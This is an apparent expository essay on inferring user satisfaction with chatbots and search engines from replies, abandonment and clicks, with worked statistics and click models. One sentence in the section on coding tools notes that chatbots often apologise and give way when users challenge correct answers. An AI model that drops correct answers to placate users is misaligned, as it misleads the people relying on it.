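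Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024, and more than four times as common by the summer of 2025. Excluding the unknowns, the share of good exchanges rose from about 75% to at least 80%. The models may have improved, but the mix of requests also changed. Users gave better ratings when they asked for information or advice than when they wanted ChatGPT to produce something, and requests for information or advice grew from a little under half of all messages to 51.6%. The user base also grew quickly, and unhappy users may have stopped using the product. The paper doesn't separate these explanations.

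The differences between topics are larger. The ratio was above seven for what the paper calls self-expression, which covers chitchat, personal reflection and role play. It was 2.7 for technical help, such as programming and calculations, and 1.7 for multimedia, such as making images. Most chitchat has no correct answer, but users can easily tell when code fails to run or a picture has the wrong number of people in it. So a low ratio may partly reflect how easily users notice mistakes. If ChatGPT was often wrong on a topic but users could rarely tell, the ratio for that topic would be high.

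People may also not make these judgements reliably. According to a blog commentary, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI validated its classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations, and people agreed with one another on interaction quality with a kappa of only 0.13, far below the 0.70 that Liu and colleagues reached. The difference may be partly due to the task, since it is easier to tell whether a message contains feedback than whether its writer was satisfied.

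Labels this noisy can still show a trend in a million conversations, because random errors would shrink the differences between topics rather than create them. Errors that vary by topic are more worrying. If the classifier labels a friendly tone as satisfaction, for example, chitchat will score well whatever the chatbot wrote. Chatterji and colleagues also compared the classifier with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that some users give, and requests for information or advice scored higher on both. But a thumbs-up is also an expression of satisfaction, so this doesn't show that the answers were correct.

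### Follow-ups in coding tools

Programmers can run the code they get, so their complaints should be better informed than most. Cursor uses a language model to read users' replies to the agent's work. Heule and Katz call it a strong sign of success when the user moves on to the next feature, and a reliable sign of failure when the user pastes a stack trace, the report a program produces when it crashes.

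*Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which estimates developers' satisfaction from their prompts, follows stricter rules. A new error message pasted without comment or a switch to an unrelated question counts as "cannot judge". An error counts as dissatisfaction only if the AI's last suggestion directly caused it.

The two approaches suit different purposes. Cursor compares versions of its agent side by side, so crashes unrelated to the agent should largely cancel out. Someone labeling a single answer as right or wrong can't rely on that. A stack trace may come from a bug that existed before the agent started, or from one that the program reached only because the agent had fixed an earlier bug. And a programmer who moves on may not have run the code yet.

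A riskier rule in *Reading Between the Lines* treats an apology from the AI as a sign that the user had just complained. Chatbots often apologise when a user challenges a correct answer, so a model that gives way easily would seem to have more dissatisfied users than one that keeps to its answer.

The pipeline in *The Verification Horizon* is the most detailed of these systems. Senior software engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work, and a Qwen model labelled 535,737 rounds from 125,528 sessions. A round is one user message and the assistant's full response. The labelling model had to quote the user's words as evidence for each label and choose "neutral" when in doubt. It separately recorded whether the user's reaction was fair, so it could label a complaint negative while noting that the assistant had done as asked.

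Leaving out the opening requests, 76.6% of rounds were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Negative rounds were almost six times as common as positive ones, whereas technical help in ChatGPT had 2.7 good exchanges for every bad one. Much of the difference probably comes from the labelling rules, because satisfied engineers usually just moved on, which most often counted as neutral. The engineers may also have been harder to please. Only 15% of the non-neutral rounds were positive, but if we follow Cursor and count moving on as success, as many as 80% of all rounds could be successful. Success rates from different classifiers are comparable only if the classifiers treat users who move on without comment in the same way.

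Even some of the positive labels are weak evidence about finished work. The paper's examples include "do it" and similar go-aheads, which engineers gave to approve a plan before the assistant had written the code. The complaints are more concrete. One engineer reported that the page had no delete button, and another that a height limit still had no effect. The labelling model attributed 56.6% of the complaints to mistakes in carrying out the request and 21.1% to misunderstanding it. The rest were mostly about omissions, unrequested changes and slow or roundabout work.

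The paper offers two checks on the labels, and neither is independent. The first is that the assistant received negative feedback in 60.8% of rounds in failed sessions and 7.6% in successful ones, but the model that labelled the feedback also labelled which sessions failed, using the same conversations. The second is that the model rated 98.9% of users' reactions as reasonable. The researchers had removed most of the assistant's tool output before labelling, so the model had little evidence for checking whether the engineers were right. The 98.9% figure is plausible for senior engineers discussing their own code, but I would not expect it to hold for the general public.

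Training offers a better test, because the researchers could measure the result on benchmarks that don't depend on users' reactions. They compared three methods on the same sessions. Standard fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate all of the assistant's responses. The reweighted version learns a little more from approved responses and a little less from rejected ones. The third method, Span-KTO, also pushes the model away from rejected responses. For each response $S$ it computes

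$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the context, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of a frozen copy from before training. The sum is positive if training has made the response more likely. Span-KTO raises $r(S)$ for responses that users approved and lowers it for those they rejected, in both cases relative to a running average. The model simply imitates the neutral responses.

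On SWE-bench Verified, standard fine-tuning scored 54.2% and Span-KTO 59.8%. On the company's internal benchmark, the scores were 14.8% and 28.1%. Reweighting gained only one point on SWE-bench Verified, and its effect depended heavily on the weight given to rejected responses. A weight of 0.8 raised the average over three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8% to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and dropping those responses altogether lowered it to 37.2%. Rejected responses evidently still contain a lot of good work. An engineer may complain about one missing button after the assistant has edited ten files correctly, and the rejection label then covers everything the assistant did in that round.

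These gains are the best evidence so far that complaints carry information about correctness, at least when experts make them about code. They don't show how much of the information came from the users. The labelling model had access to the assistant's responses as well as the complaints, so its labels may partly reflect its own assessment of the responses, despite the rule about quoting. Comparing the labels with those from a model without access to the users' replies would help separate the two.

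### Does it help to know what the user objected to?

Span-KTO uses only whether a user approved or rejected a response. Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint adds anything. For each answer that a user had complained about, they had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements, one from the original request alone and one from the request and the complaint. A reward model, which scores the quality of answers, then compared the two. On the LMSYS conversations, the replacements informed by the complaint won 48% of the comparisons when the reward model was also given the complaint, and 19% when it was given only the original request.

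The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 replacements of each kind. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on a sample from WildBench, whose questions are longer and more detailed. GPT-4 graded the answers.

| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint used |
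|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and hurt in all four on WildBench.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the AI graders are at fault. They took the answers of OpenAI's o3 model to 500 hard questions and had another model plant errors of four kinds. In one example, the error removed the condition that limited a database command to inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. A larger and a smaller model then tried to repair the answers. Feedback that explained how to fix the error raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. In a smaller test, feedback that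 said only that the answer was wrong raised the fix rate by 3.4 percentage points for the larger model and 10.3 for the smaller one.

Every answer in this experiment was supposed to contain an error, so the feedback was always right. The experiment therefore measures how useful correct complaints are. Real users are sometimes mistaken, and a model that follows a mistaken correction may make a correct answer wrong.

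The researchers next picked out the cases in which only the answer informed by feedback had fixed the error, and asked an AI judge which of the two answers was better. The judge chose the repaired answer in 54.6% of cases for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller. With feedback from real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. (The judge could also declare a tie, and ties counted as failures, so 34% doesn't mean that it preferred the unrepaired answer in all the other cases.)

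The judge could recognise the planted errors. It preferred the original answers to the corrupted ones, which differed in little else, at least 96.6% of the time. It had more trouble when the two answers differed in many ways. Models that repaired an answer without feedback made more stylistic changes, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge gave those changes too much weight.

That conclusion is well supported for the planted errors, where human annotators agreed closely with the automatic check that decided whether an error was fixed (kappa 0.81). For real conversations the kappa was only 0.24, on 63 examples, which weakens both main results. Feedback also raised the fix rates in real conversations, but those rates count answers that addressed the complaint, so a model that has read the complaint has an advantage even if the complaint was misguided. The 34% and 54% depend on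 the same check. If it was often wrong about which answer had been repaired, the judge may have been right to disagree with it. The annotators couldn't settle this by hand because they found the long answers too difficult to compare.

Grader bias also can't easily explain all of Liu and colleagues' findings. Their reward model was no better than evenly split even when its input included the complaint, and the fall from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench is large.

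A simpler explanation is that many complaints apply only to the person who made them. The filter that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used rejected just over half of real feedback for this reason, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions. Liu and colleagues used no such filter. If a user complains that a pasta recipe should have been vegan, the model has what it needs to fix that answer, but training on the complaint teaches it to give vegan recipes to people who only asked for pasta. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar, that learning to guess unspoken wishes makes a model follow detailed instructions less closely, which would hurt its performance most on WildBench.

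On this reading both papers can be right, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested repairs to individual answers and did no training. The argument about graders doesn't apply to the gains in *The Verification Horizon*, because SWE-bench uses tests. But Liu and colleagues also trained models on approval and rejection alone, and Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat. The methods differed in several ways, and so did the users. The engineers needed working code, whereas many people in the LMSYS data were trying out a chatbot.

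## Interpreting abandonment: users who leave without a word

A user who closes the window may have found what they needed, given up, believed a wrong answer or been interrupted. The log looks the same in all four cases. Leaving is the most ambiguous of the three reactions, because a retry contains the user's own words and an accept leaves code that someone can inspect later. It is also unavoidable, because every conversation ends with an answer that gets no reply.

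### Good and bad abandonment

In search, a query is abandoned when the user doesn't click on anything afterward. Search engineers long treated this as a failure, and some worked specifically to reduce it. That was reasonable when a results page was a list of links, but search engines then began to display weather forecasts, share prices and phone numbers on the page itself, so people could get what they wanted without clicking.

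Google researchers Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) coined the term "good abandonment" in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* for cases where the results page met the user's need, so the user had no reason to click or search again. To estimate how common it was, they sampled queries from one week in autumn 2008 that had no click or further query within 24 hours. They took 400 mobile and 400 desktop queries from each of the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each kind from China.

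They couldn't ask the users, so they judged each query in two steps. First they looked at the query alone and decided whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need. "1 USD in GBP" passed, but "free ringtones" failed because that user wanted a file. Then they looked at the page Google returned. "Taxi fare nyc from la guardia" passed the first step but failed the second because the page didn't show a fare.

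The first step sets an upper limit on good abandonment. Including doubtful cases, 54.8% of abandoned mobile queries in the United States could have been good abandonment, against 31.8% on desktop. The figures were lower in China (49.8% and 23.3%) and Japan (32.3% and 19.0%), but mobile was higher than desktop in all three countries. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) cites smaller numbers from the same study, 36% for US mobile and 14.3% for desktop. Neither number is in the original text. They are probably the shares of queries that clearly passed both steps, which Li and colleagues show only in a chart.

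All of these estimates are guesses about strangers' intentions, as the researchers knew. One of them was watching a basketball game and searched for "iupui", the name of one of the teams. Under their rules this was a search for a website, so they would have counted leaving without a click as bad. But he only wanted to know what the letters stood for, and he found the answer on the results page.

### Asking people why they left

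*Leaving So Soon?* (2012), by Diriye and colleagues, asked people directly at the moment they left. According to Abualsaud's doctoral thesis, *Users, Queries, and Bad Abandonment in Web Search* (2021), 186 people on Microsoft's campus installed a browser plug-in that questioned them whenever they abandoned a query. They were dissatisfied with the results in 41% of cases and satisfied in 31%.

The other 27% had nothing to do with either. In 13% of cases the person had thought of a better query before looking at the results, in 3% the search wasn't important enough to continue, and in 1% something interrupted it. The remaining 10% had "other" reasons. (The paper puts the unrelated share at one in five, closer to the 17% total without "other".) Leaving was therefore only a weak sign of dissatisfaction. Even among people who left because of the results, 43% were satisfied.

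Search companies can't ask every user why they abandoned a query, so researchers have tried to infer the reason from behaviour. Williams and colleagues gave 60 people five small tasks on a phone, such as finding a sports score, and collected 461 abandoned queries with satisfaction ratings. They also sampled about 3,500 abandoned queries from a digital assistant's logs and paid people to judge whether each user had been satisfied. They trained classifiers on details of the query and session, including whether the user searched again, and on what they called gestures, which covered scrolling and how long each part of the page was visible.

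| Method of classifying an abandoned query | Correct, phone tasks | Correct, logged searches |
|---|---|---|
| Always bad | 68% | 55% |
| Good unless the user rephrased the query | 61% | 53% |
| Classifier using the query and session | 73% | 64% |
| Classifier using gestures | 70% | 64% |
| Classifier using both | 75% | 68% |

On the phone tasks, the best classifier was only seven percentage points more accurate than a rule that labels every abandonment bad. Accuracy understates its value, because that rule never identifies a good abandonment and the classifier found 78% of them. Still, 41% of the abandonments it labelled good were bad. The labels also made the task easier than it would be in practice. Participants rated whole tasks, so the researchers assumed that every query before the last one had failed. A classifier that uses the presence of a later query as an input is therefore given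 part of the answer. The labels for the logged searches were also uncertain, because the first two judges of a query agreed only 73% of the time.

The second row of the table matters most for AI products because it shows the results of counting no complaint as success. In both datasets, users were satisfied in fewer than half of the queries that passed this rule.

Total time on the page had no significant correlation with satisfaction. But people who looked longer at a direct answer were slightly more likely to be satisfied, and people who scrolled a lot and kept many ordinary results in view were less likely to be. This comparison isn't possible with a chatbot, because its reply fills the whole screen, and a long look at the reply could mean interest or confusion.

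Williams and colleagues could have raised accuracy to 78% on the phone tasks by giving the classifier data on what the page contained, such as a weather box. They decided against it because, if a weather box counted as evidence of satisfaction, a search engine could improve its score by showing more of them.

Microsoft made a similar change in practice. In *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction*, Machmouchi writes that Bing's engineers first took certain elements on the page as a sign of success, but ended up relying on the user's behaviour across the whole session. In *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) added a good-abandonment classifier to a live measure of search success and tested it on traffic from millions of users. The classifier changed the measure significantly, so how a team interprets abandonment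 can affect which version of a product appears better.

### Experiments on giving up

Unlike surveys and logs, an experiment by Abualsaud and two colleagues controlled the quality of the search results. Sixty people looked up 12 facts, such as the length of the Las Vegas monorail. For most questions, the first results page contained either one useful link, at a rank the researchers chose, or none. The researchers also removed the answer from the text under the links, so nobody could find it without clicking.

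"Abandonment" here means searching again without a click, which in an AI product would be a retry. Participants had to find the answer, so they couldn't leave. They abandoned the page 92% of the time when it had no useful link, 17% when the useful link came first, 42% when it came second, and 72% when it came eighth, where it was visible only after scrolling.

People were 5.5 times as likely to abandon a page of search results with nothing useful on it as a page with the right link at the top. The ratio fell to 2.2 when the right link was in second place and to 1.3 when it was in eighth. In a second experiment, Abualsaud used eye tracking and found that people who saw the relevant result nearly always clicked it, and that those who gave up mostly hadn't seen it. This may explain why the link's position mattered. Someone who leaves a long chatbot answer may likewise have missed a correct sentence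 in the sixth paragraph.

Abualsaud found no clear relation between the quality of the results and how long people took to give up, which was a median of 7.7 seconds. In a later experiment on phones, people gave up fastest when all the results were about the same wrong topic. If the same is true of AI answers, quick exits would point to obvious mistakes but would not reveal plausible ones.

One group of participants also abandoned pages readily, while another kept reading unless nothing on the page was relevant. The first group finished sooner, in an average of 86 seconds compared with 112, so abandoning pages seems to have been an efficient way for them to search. A product with many users like these would record more abandonment at the same level of quality.

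### When every answer is meant to end the search

As many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. If a search without a click counted as a failure, as it did under the old rule, Google would be failing about two-thirds of the time. One reason for the trend toward fewer clicks is AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above the search results. Designers of such summaries, and of chatbots, hope users will leave because they need nothing further.

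Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

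These differences don't show that the summaries caused people to leave. Google tends to show summaries for questions and long queries, which may be easier to answer on the results page. Pew's researchers also reran the searches in April to find out which ones had summaries, so some users may have seen a different page. They counted a session as over once the user had left the browser for five seconds, whereas Li and colleagues waited 24 hours. Whatever cut-off a developer chooses, a user who asks a rival chatbot the same question will count as having left.

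An experiment shows that AI summaries cause people to click on fewer search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for those who couldn't, and they were 33% more likely to click nothing. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen give this increase as 34.5%.

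Yet the two groups gave similar answers when asked how easily they had found information and how good the results were. A survey about two weeks of searching could miss a small difference, but these answers don't support the large change a developer would have inferred from abandonment alone. A developer who counted abandonment as failure would have concluded that the summaries made search much worse, and one who counted it as success would have concluded that they made it much better.

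The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports a test of how often these summaries are right. The start-up Oumi ran the test for the New York Times, using 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Google objected that the study had "serious holes". The answers also became harder to check, because the linked pages did not confirm 56% of the correct answers in the second round, up from 37% in the first.

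The newest measurement uses a different standard, which is whether the cited pages support each claim. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected the summaries that Google showed for trending searches in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the pages cited. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They did not mention 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

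This measures whether the sources support a claim, not whether the claim is true. A summary can repeat a source's mistake or state a fact that its sources omit. Xu and colleagues also left out pages on social platforms such as YouTube and Facebook, which are among the sites Google cites most, so some claims that seemed unsupported may have had support there.

Few users would discover any of this. In Pew's data, people clicked a link inside the summary on just 1% of visits. A user who reads the wrong year for an event can leave after the same few seconds, and just as satisfied, as one who reads the right year. The classifiers described above are trained to recognise satisfied users, so they can't tell these two apart.

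Suppose that 91% of summaries are right, as in Oumi's second round, and that 60% of users leave after reading a right one. Suppose also that one user in five notices a wrong summary and keeps searching, while the rest behave as if it were right, so that 48% leave. (The last three numbers are invented.) Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.91 \times 0.6}{0.91 \times 0.6 + 0.09 \times 0.48} \approx 0.927.$$

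When a user leaves, the chance that the summary was right rises from 91% to 92.7%, and when the user does something else, it falls to 88.6%. Both figures are high almost entirely because we already knew that the summaries are usually right.

### Silence as missing data

A developer can ignore departures and judge a chatbot's answers only by the replies users send next, as OpenAI does with its classifier. The last answer in a conversation is then never counted, because no reply follows it. This method leaves out a user who gets a correct fact on the first attempt and leaves, but counts nine answers for a user who struggles through ten attempts.

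This would do little harm if the users who reply were a random sample, but they aren't. Let $q$ be the share of users who are satisfied, $r_1$ the probability that a satisfied user replies with approval, and $r_0$ the probability that a dissatisfied user replies with a complaint. If nobody praises an answer they dislike or complains about one they like, then

$$\frac{\text{approvals}}{\text{complaints}} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{r_1}{r_0}.$$

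If 80 of 100 users are satisfied, and 10% of the satisfied users reply but 40% of the dissatisfied ones do, there will be eight approvals and eight complaints. The success rate will look like 50% instead of 80%. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Collecting more conversations makes the estimate more precise, but it will still be about 50%.

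The example from the discussion of retries shows how much depends on the treatment of silence. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are correct. Users complain about 40% of the wrong answers and 8% of the correct ones, which makes 176 complaints. Now suppose that they also express approval after 12% of the correct answers and 4% of the wrong ones, which makes 96 approvals. The other 728 users leave without a word. The developer can calculate the success rate in three ways:

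- If silence counts as success, the rate is $(96 + 728)/1000 = 82.4\%$.
- If silence counts as failure, it is $96/1000 = 9.6\%$.
- If silence counts as missing, it is $96/(96 + 176) = 35.3\%$.

None of these is close to the true figure of 70%. Of the silent users, 560 had received a correct answer and 168 a wrong one. The share of silent users is realistic, since a similar share of the Qwen engineers' rounds was neutral.

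The three rates also respond differently when users' habits change. In the next table, 70% of the answers are correct in every row.

| Users' habits | Silence as success | Silence as failure | Silence as missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 82.4% | 9.6% | 35.3% |
| Half as many approvals and complaints | 91.2% | 4.8% | 35.3% |
| Half as many complaints, same approvals | 91.2% | 9.6% | 52.2% |

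Treating silence as missing data keeps a general fall in replies from distorting the success rate. But if users become less willing to complain, the rate rises from 35.3% to 52.2% with no improvement in the answers. Dissatisfied users might stop complaining because complaints never helped, or because they have moved to another product.

Agarwal and Sen had the second problem with a third group of participants, whom they sent to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for every query. So many of them dropped out, or installed other extensions to get around it, that the researchers treat this group's results as exploratory. A company that looks only at its remaining users is also missing data from the people who left, and it usually doesn't know how many left or why.

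A developer who knows nothing about the silent users can only estimate satisfaction as a range. If the developer takes every reply at face value, the true satisfaction rate is between 9.6% (if all 728 silent users were dissatisfied) and 82.4% (if all were satisfied). The width of the range equals the share of users who said nothing. This range isn't guaranteed to contain the rate of correct answers, because 56 of the complaints were about correct answers and 12 of the approvals were for wrong ones.

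Narrowing the range requires information about the people who left. Diriye and colleagues got it by asking them, and a chatbot company could put one question to a random sample of departing users. Some would ignore it, so the same uncertainty would remain for a smaller group. Those who answered could say whether they were satisfied, but a user who believed a wrong answer would also report being satisfied.

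## Estimating what users examined: click models

Even users who say why they left may not know which parts of an output they missed. Someone who ignores the third of five suggestions may have rejected it or never looked at it, and the log is the same either way. Search engines have the same problem, since most links on a results page get no click. Researchers first measured where people looked, then built click models, which estimate what users examined from clicks alone.

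### Where people look

For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of Cornell University students while they used Google to answer ten questions. Five questions required finding a particular web page, and five required finding a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The students wrote their own queries, and 29 of them produced usable recordings.

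Students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. In a later phase of the study, they clicked the first result on 36 of 85 unaltered pages and the second on 7. Attention fell faster after the second result and dropped again after the sixth, roughly where the screen ended. The table shows which results students had looked at by the time they clicked.

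| Result viewed | Before a click on result 1 | Before a click on result 3 | Before a click on result 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.6% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 82.6% | 63.6% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 95.7% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 17.3% | 47.8% | 63.6% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 21.7% | 100% |

(The eye tracker missed some looks, which is why only 90.6% of students seem to have seen the first result before clicking it.)

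Students who clicked the first search result had rarely looked at the fifth, so the missing click on the fifth provides almost no evidence about its quality. But students who clicked the third had usually seen the second and passed over it. Joachims and colleagues therefore treated a clicked result as better than any unclicked result above it. This rule agreed with human judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time.

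The rule produces evidence only against results that the search engine ranked highly. Chapelle and Zhang (2009) warn in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* that a ranking trained on this evidence tends to reverse the existing one.

In the later phase, the researchers secretly changed the order of the results. One group of students saw Google's original order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. With the page reversed, students looked further down, and the average position of the results they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03, so position alone did not determine their clicks. But they clicked less often (0.64 times per query, down from 0.80), and they chose worse results. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), judges ranked the results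 by how promising they looked. The clicked results had an average rank of 2.10 in the original order and 2.45 in the reversed one. Evidently, users click some mediocre results when the others they see are poor that they would not click if the others were better.

Only 16 students in this phase produced usable eye recordings, five or six per group. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, later repeated the three conditions with 25 students in Germany. Position influenced what these students looked at more than relevance did, but relevance had a much larger influence than position on what they clicked. When the results were in reverse order, about half of the students clicked the last one, which Google had ranked first. Most were studying library science or a similar subject, so they may have been unusually careful searchers.

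### Not seen or not wanted

Neither experiment controlled how many useful results were on the page, but the eye-tracking experiment mentioned in the discussion of abandonment did. In *Patterns of Search Result Examination*, Abualsaud and Smucker (2019) gave 24 desktop users ten pages each, with exactly one link per page leading to the answer, and measured how long they looked at that link.

| Time spent looking at the useful link | Searches | Clicked it | Searched again |
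|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.2 seconds | 75 | 1% | 85% |
| 0.2 to 1 second | 45 | 58% | 40% |
| 1 second or more | 120 | 88% | 12% |

In the remaining searches, users clicked a wrong link. The 88% may overstate the effect of seeing the link, because people look longer at something they are about to click. If we count every look of at least 0.2 seconds, users clicked the link 80% of the time. Among users who looked at the link for at least a second, its position had no clear effect on whether they clicked it.

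These results fit what search researchers call the examination hypothesis, which is that a user clicks a result if and only if they examine it and find it attractive. In symbols, with $C$ for a click, $E$ for examination and $A$ for attraction,

$$C = 1 \iff E = 1 \text{ and } A = 1.$$

Attraction here means perceived relevance. The user has seen only a title and a few lines of text, and may find after clicking that the page is useless.

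The position-based model adds the assumption that examination depends only on rank. If $\alpha_u$ is the probability that result $u$ attracts a user who examines it, and $\beta_k$ is the probability that a user examines rank $k$, then

$$P(C = 1 \mid u, k) = \alpha_u \beta_k.$$

Suppose 40% of the people who examine a result click it. If all users examine the first position and half examine the second, the result gets clicks in 40% of searches when it is first and 20% when it is second. If we know $\beta_k$, the probability that a user examines position $k$, we can divide the click rate by it to recover the 40%. Weighting clicks by propensity uses the same idea.

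*Position Bias in Features* (Demsyn-Jones, 2024) shows that estimating $\beta_k$ from the average click rate at each rank exaggerates position bias, because search engines usually put better results higher. Suppose again that half of users examine the second place, but that 40% of those who see a result there click on it, compared with 60% for results in first place. The click rates are then 60% for first place and 20% for second, and we would wrongly conclude that only a third of users look at the second place.

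The assumption that only rank matters is also doubtful. Abualsaud and Smucker classified 13 of their 24 desktop users as "economic", meaning they looked at relatively little before deciding. When the useful link was off the bottom of the screen, these users searched again without clicking 87% of the time. People also looked at fewer results after typing a vague query, perhaps because they expected it to fail. A single $\beta_k$ averages over these differences.

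### The cascade model

Whether a user examines a result also depends on the results above it. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008) altered the rankings of a major search engine and used the resulting clicks to test four explanations of position bias. They found that a cascade model, in which users read from the top and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile result, best explained clicks in the top few ranks. Models in which attention simply declines with rank fitted the data poorly.

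In the cascade model, a user who skips a result always goes on to the next, and a user who clicks never comes back. To click result $i$, a user must therefore have skipped everything above it:

$$P(C_i = 1) = \alpha_i \prod_{j=1}^{i-1} (1 - \alpha_j).$$

For example, a list might have three results that attract 60%, 50% and 50% of the people who examine them. Everyone examines the first, and 60% click it and leave. The other 40% examine the second, and half of them (20% of all users) click it and leave. The remaining 20% examine the third, and half of them click it. The last 10% examine all three without clicking.

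Now replace the first result with a poor one that attracts only 10%, and leave the other two where they are.

| Result | Examined, good first result | Clicked, good first result | Examined, poor first result | Clicked, poor first result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 90% | 45% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 45% | 22.5% |

The third result's click rate more than doubles, although neither its content nor its rank has changed. The position-based model can't represent this, because it has only one examination probability for third place. With the cascade model, we can recover each result's attractiveness by dividing its clicks by the number of users who reached it. With the good first result, 400 users in 1,000 searches reach the second result and 200 of them click it, so its attractiveness is 50%.

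The cascade model does not cover people who click a result, find it disappointing and return to the list, or people who give up partway down it.

### Attractiveness and satisfaction

Chapelle and Zhang, who worked at Yahoo, addressed both problems with a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of a sequence in which each step depends on the one before. Its users also read from the top and click whatever attracts them. After clicking result $u$, a user is satisfied with probability $\sigma_u$ and stops. A user who isn't satisfied, whether or not they clicked, continues to the next result with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise gives up. The probability of examining the next result is therefore

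$$P(E_{i+1} = 1) = P(E_i = 1) \times \gamma\,(1 - \alpha_i \sigma_i).$$

If $\gamma$ and every $\sigma$ equal 1, this is the cascade model. In the example with the good first result, suppose only half of the users who click it are satisfied and $\gamma = 0.9$. Then $0.9 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.5) = 63\%$ of users examine the second result, compared with 40% in the cascade model.

The product $\alpha_u \sigma_u$ is the probability that a user who examines a result ends up satisfied by it. Suppose a page with a sensational title attracts clicks from 80% of the users who examine it and satisfies 30% of those who click, while a page with a dull title attracts 40% and satisfies 90%. If equal numbers of users examine each result, the sensational page gets twice as many clicks, but the dull one satisfies more users (36% against 24%).

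Chapelle and Zhang call this product the result's relevance, as distinct from its perceived relevance. Relevance in this sense still doesn't measure correctness, because the model estimates satisfaction from whether the user stopped searching, and users also stop when they believe a wrong answer.

### Fitting the models

A log records clicks but not which results users examined, so we have to estimate the parameters indirectly, usually with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing the missing information and updating the parameters. Suppose a result gets 40 clicks from 100 appearances in first place and 20 clicks from 100 appearances in second. We assume that everybody examines first place and start with a guess of 0.5 for both $\alpha$ and $\beta_2$.

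1. For each unclicked appearance in second place, calculate the probability that the user looked, and the probability that the result would have attracted the user:

$$P(E=1 \mid C=0) = \frac{\beta_2(1-\alpha)}{1-\alpha\beta_2}, \qquad P(A=1 \mid C=0) = \frac{\alpha(1-\beta_2)}{1-\alpha\beta_2}.$$

With the starting guesses, both are one third.

2. Use these probabilities as fractional counts. Every click was also a look, so second place had 20 looks from clicks and about 26.7 from the 80 unclicked appearances, which makes $\beta_2 = 0.467$. The result attracted users 40 times in first place and about 46.7 times in second, out of 200, which makes $\alpha = 0.433$.

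3. Repeat both steps with the new values until they stop changing. Here they settle at $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$.

In practice, the method estimates the values for every result and every rank together. It works only if some results appear at more than one rank. If this result had always appeared second, any two values whose product is 0.2 would have fitted equally well.

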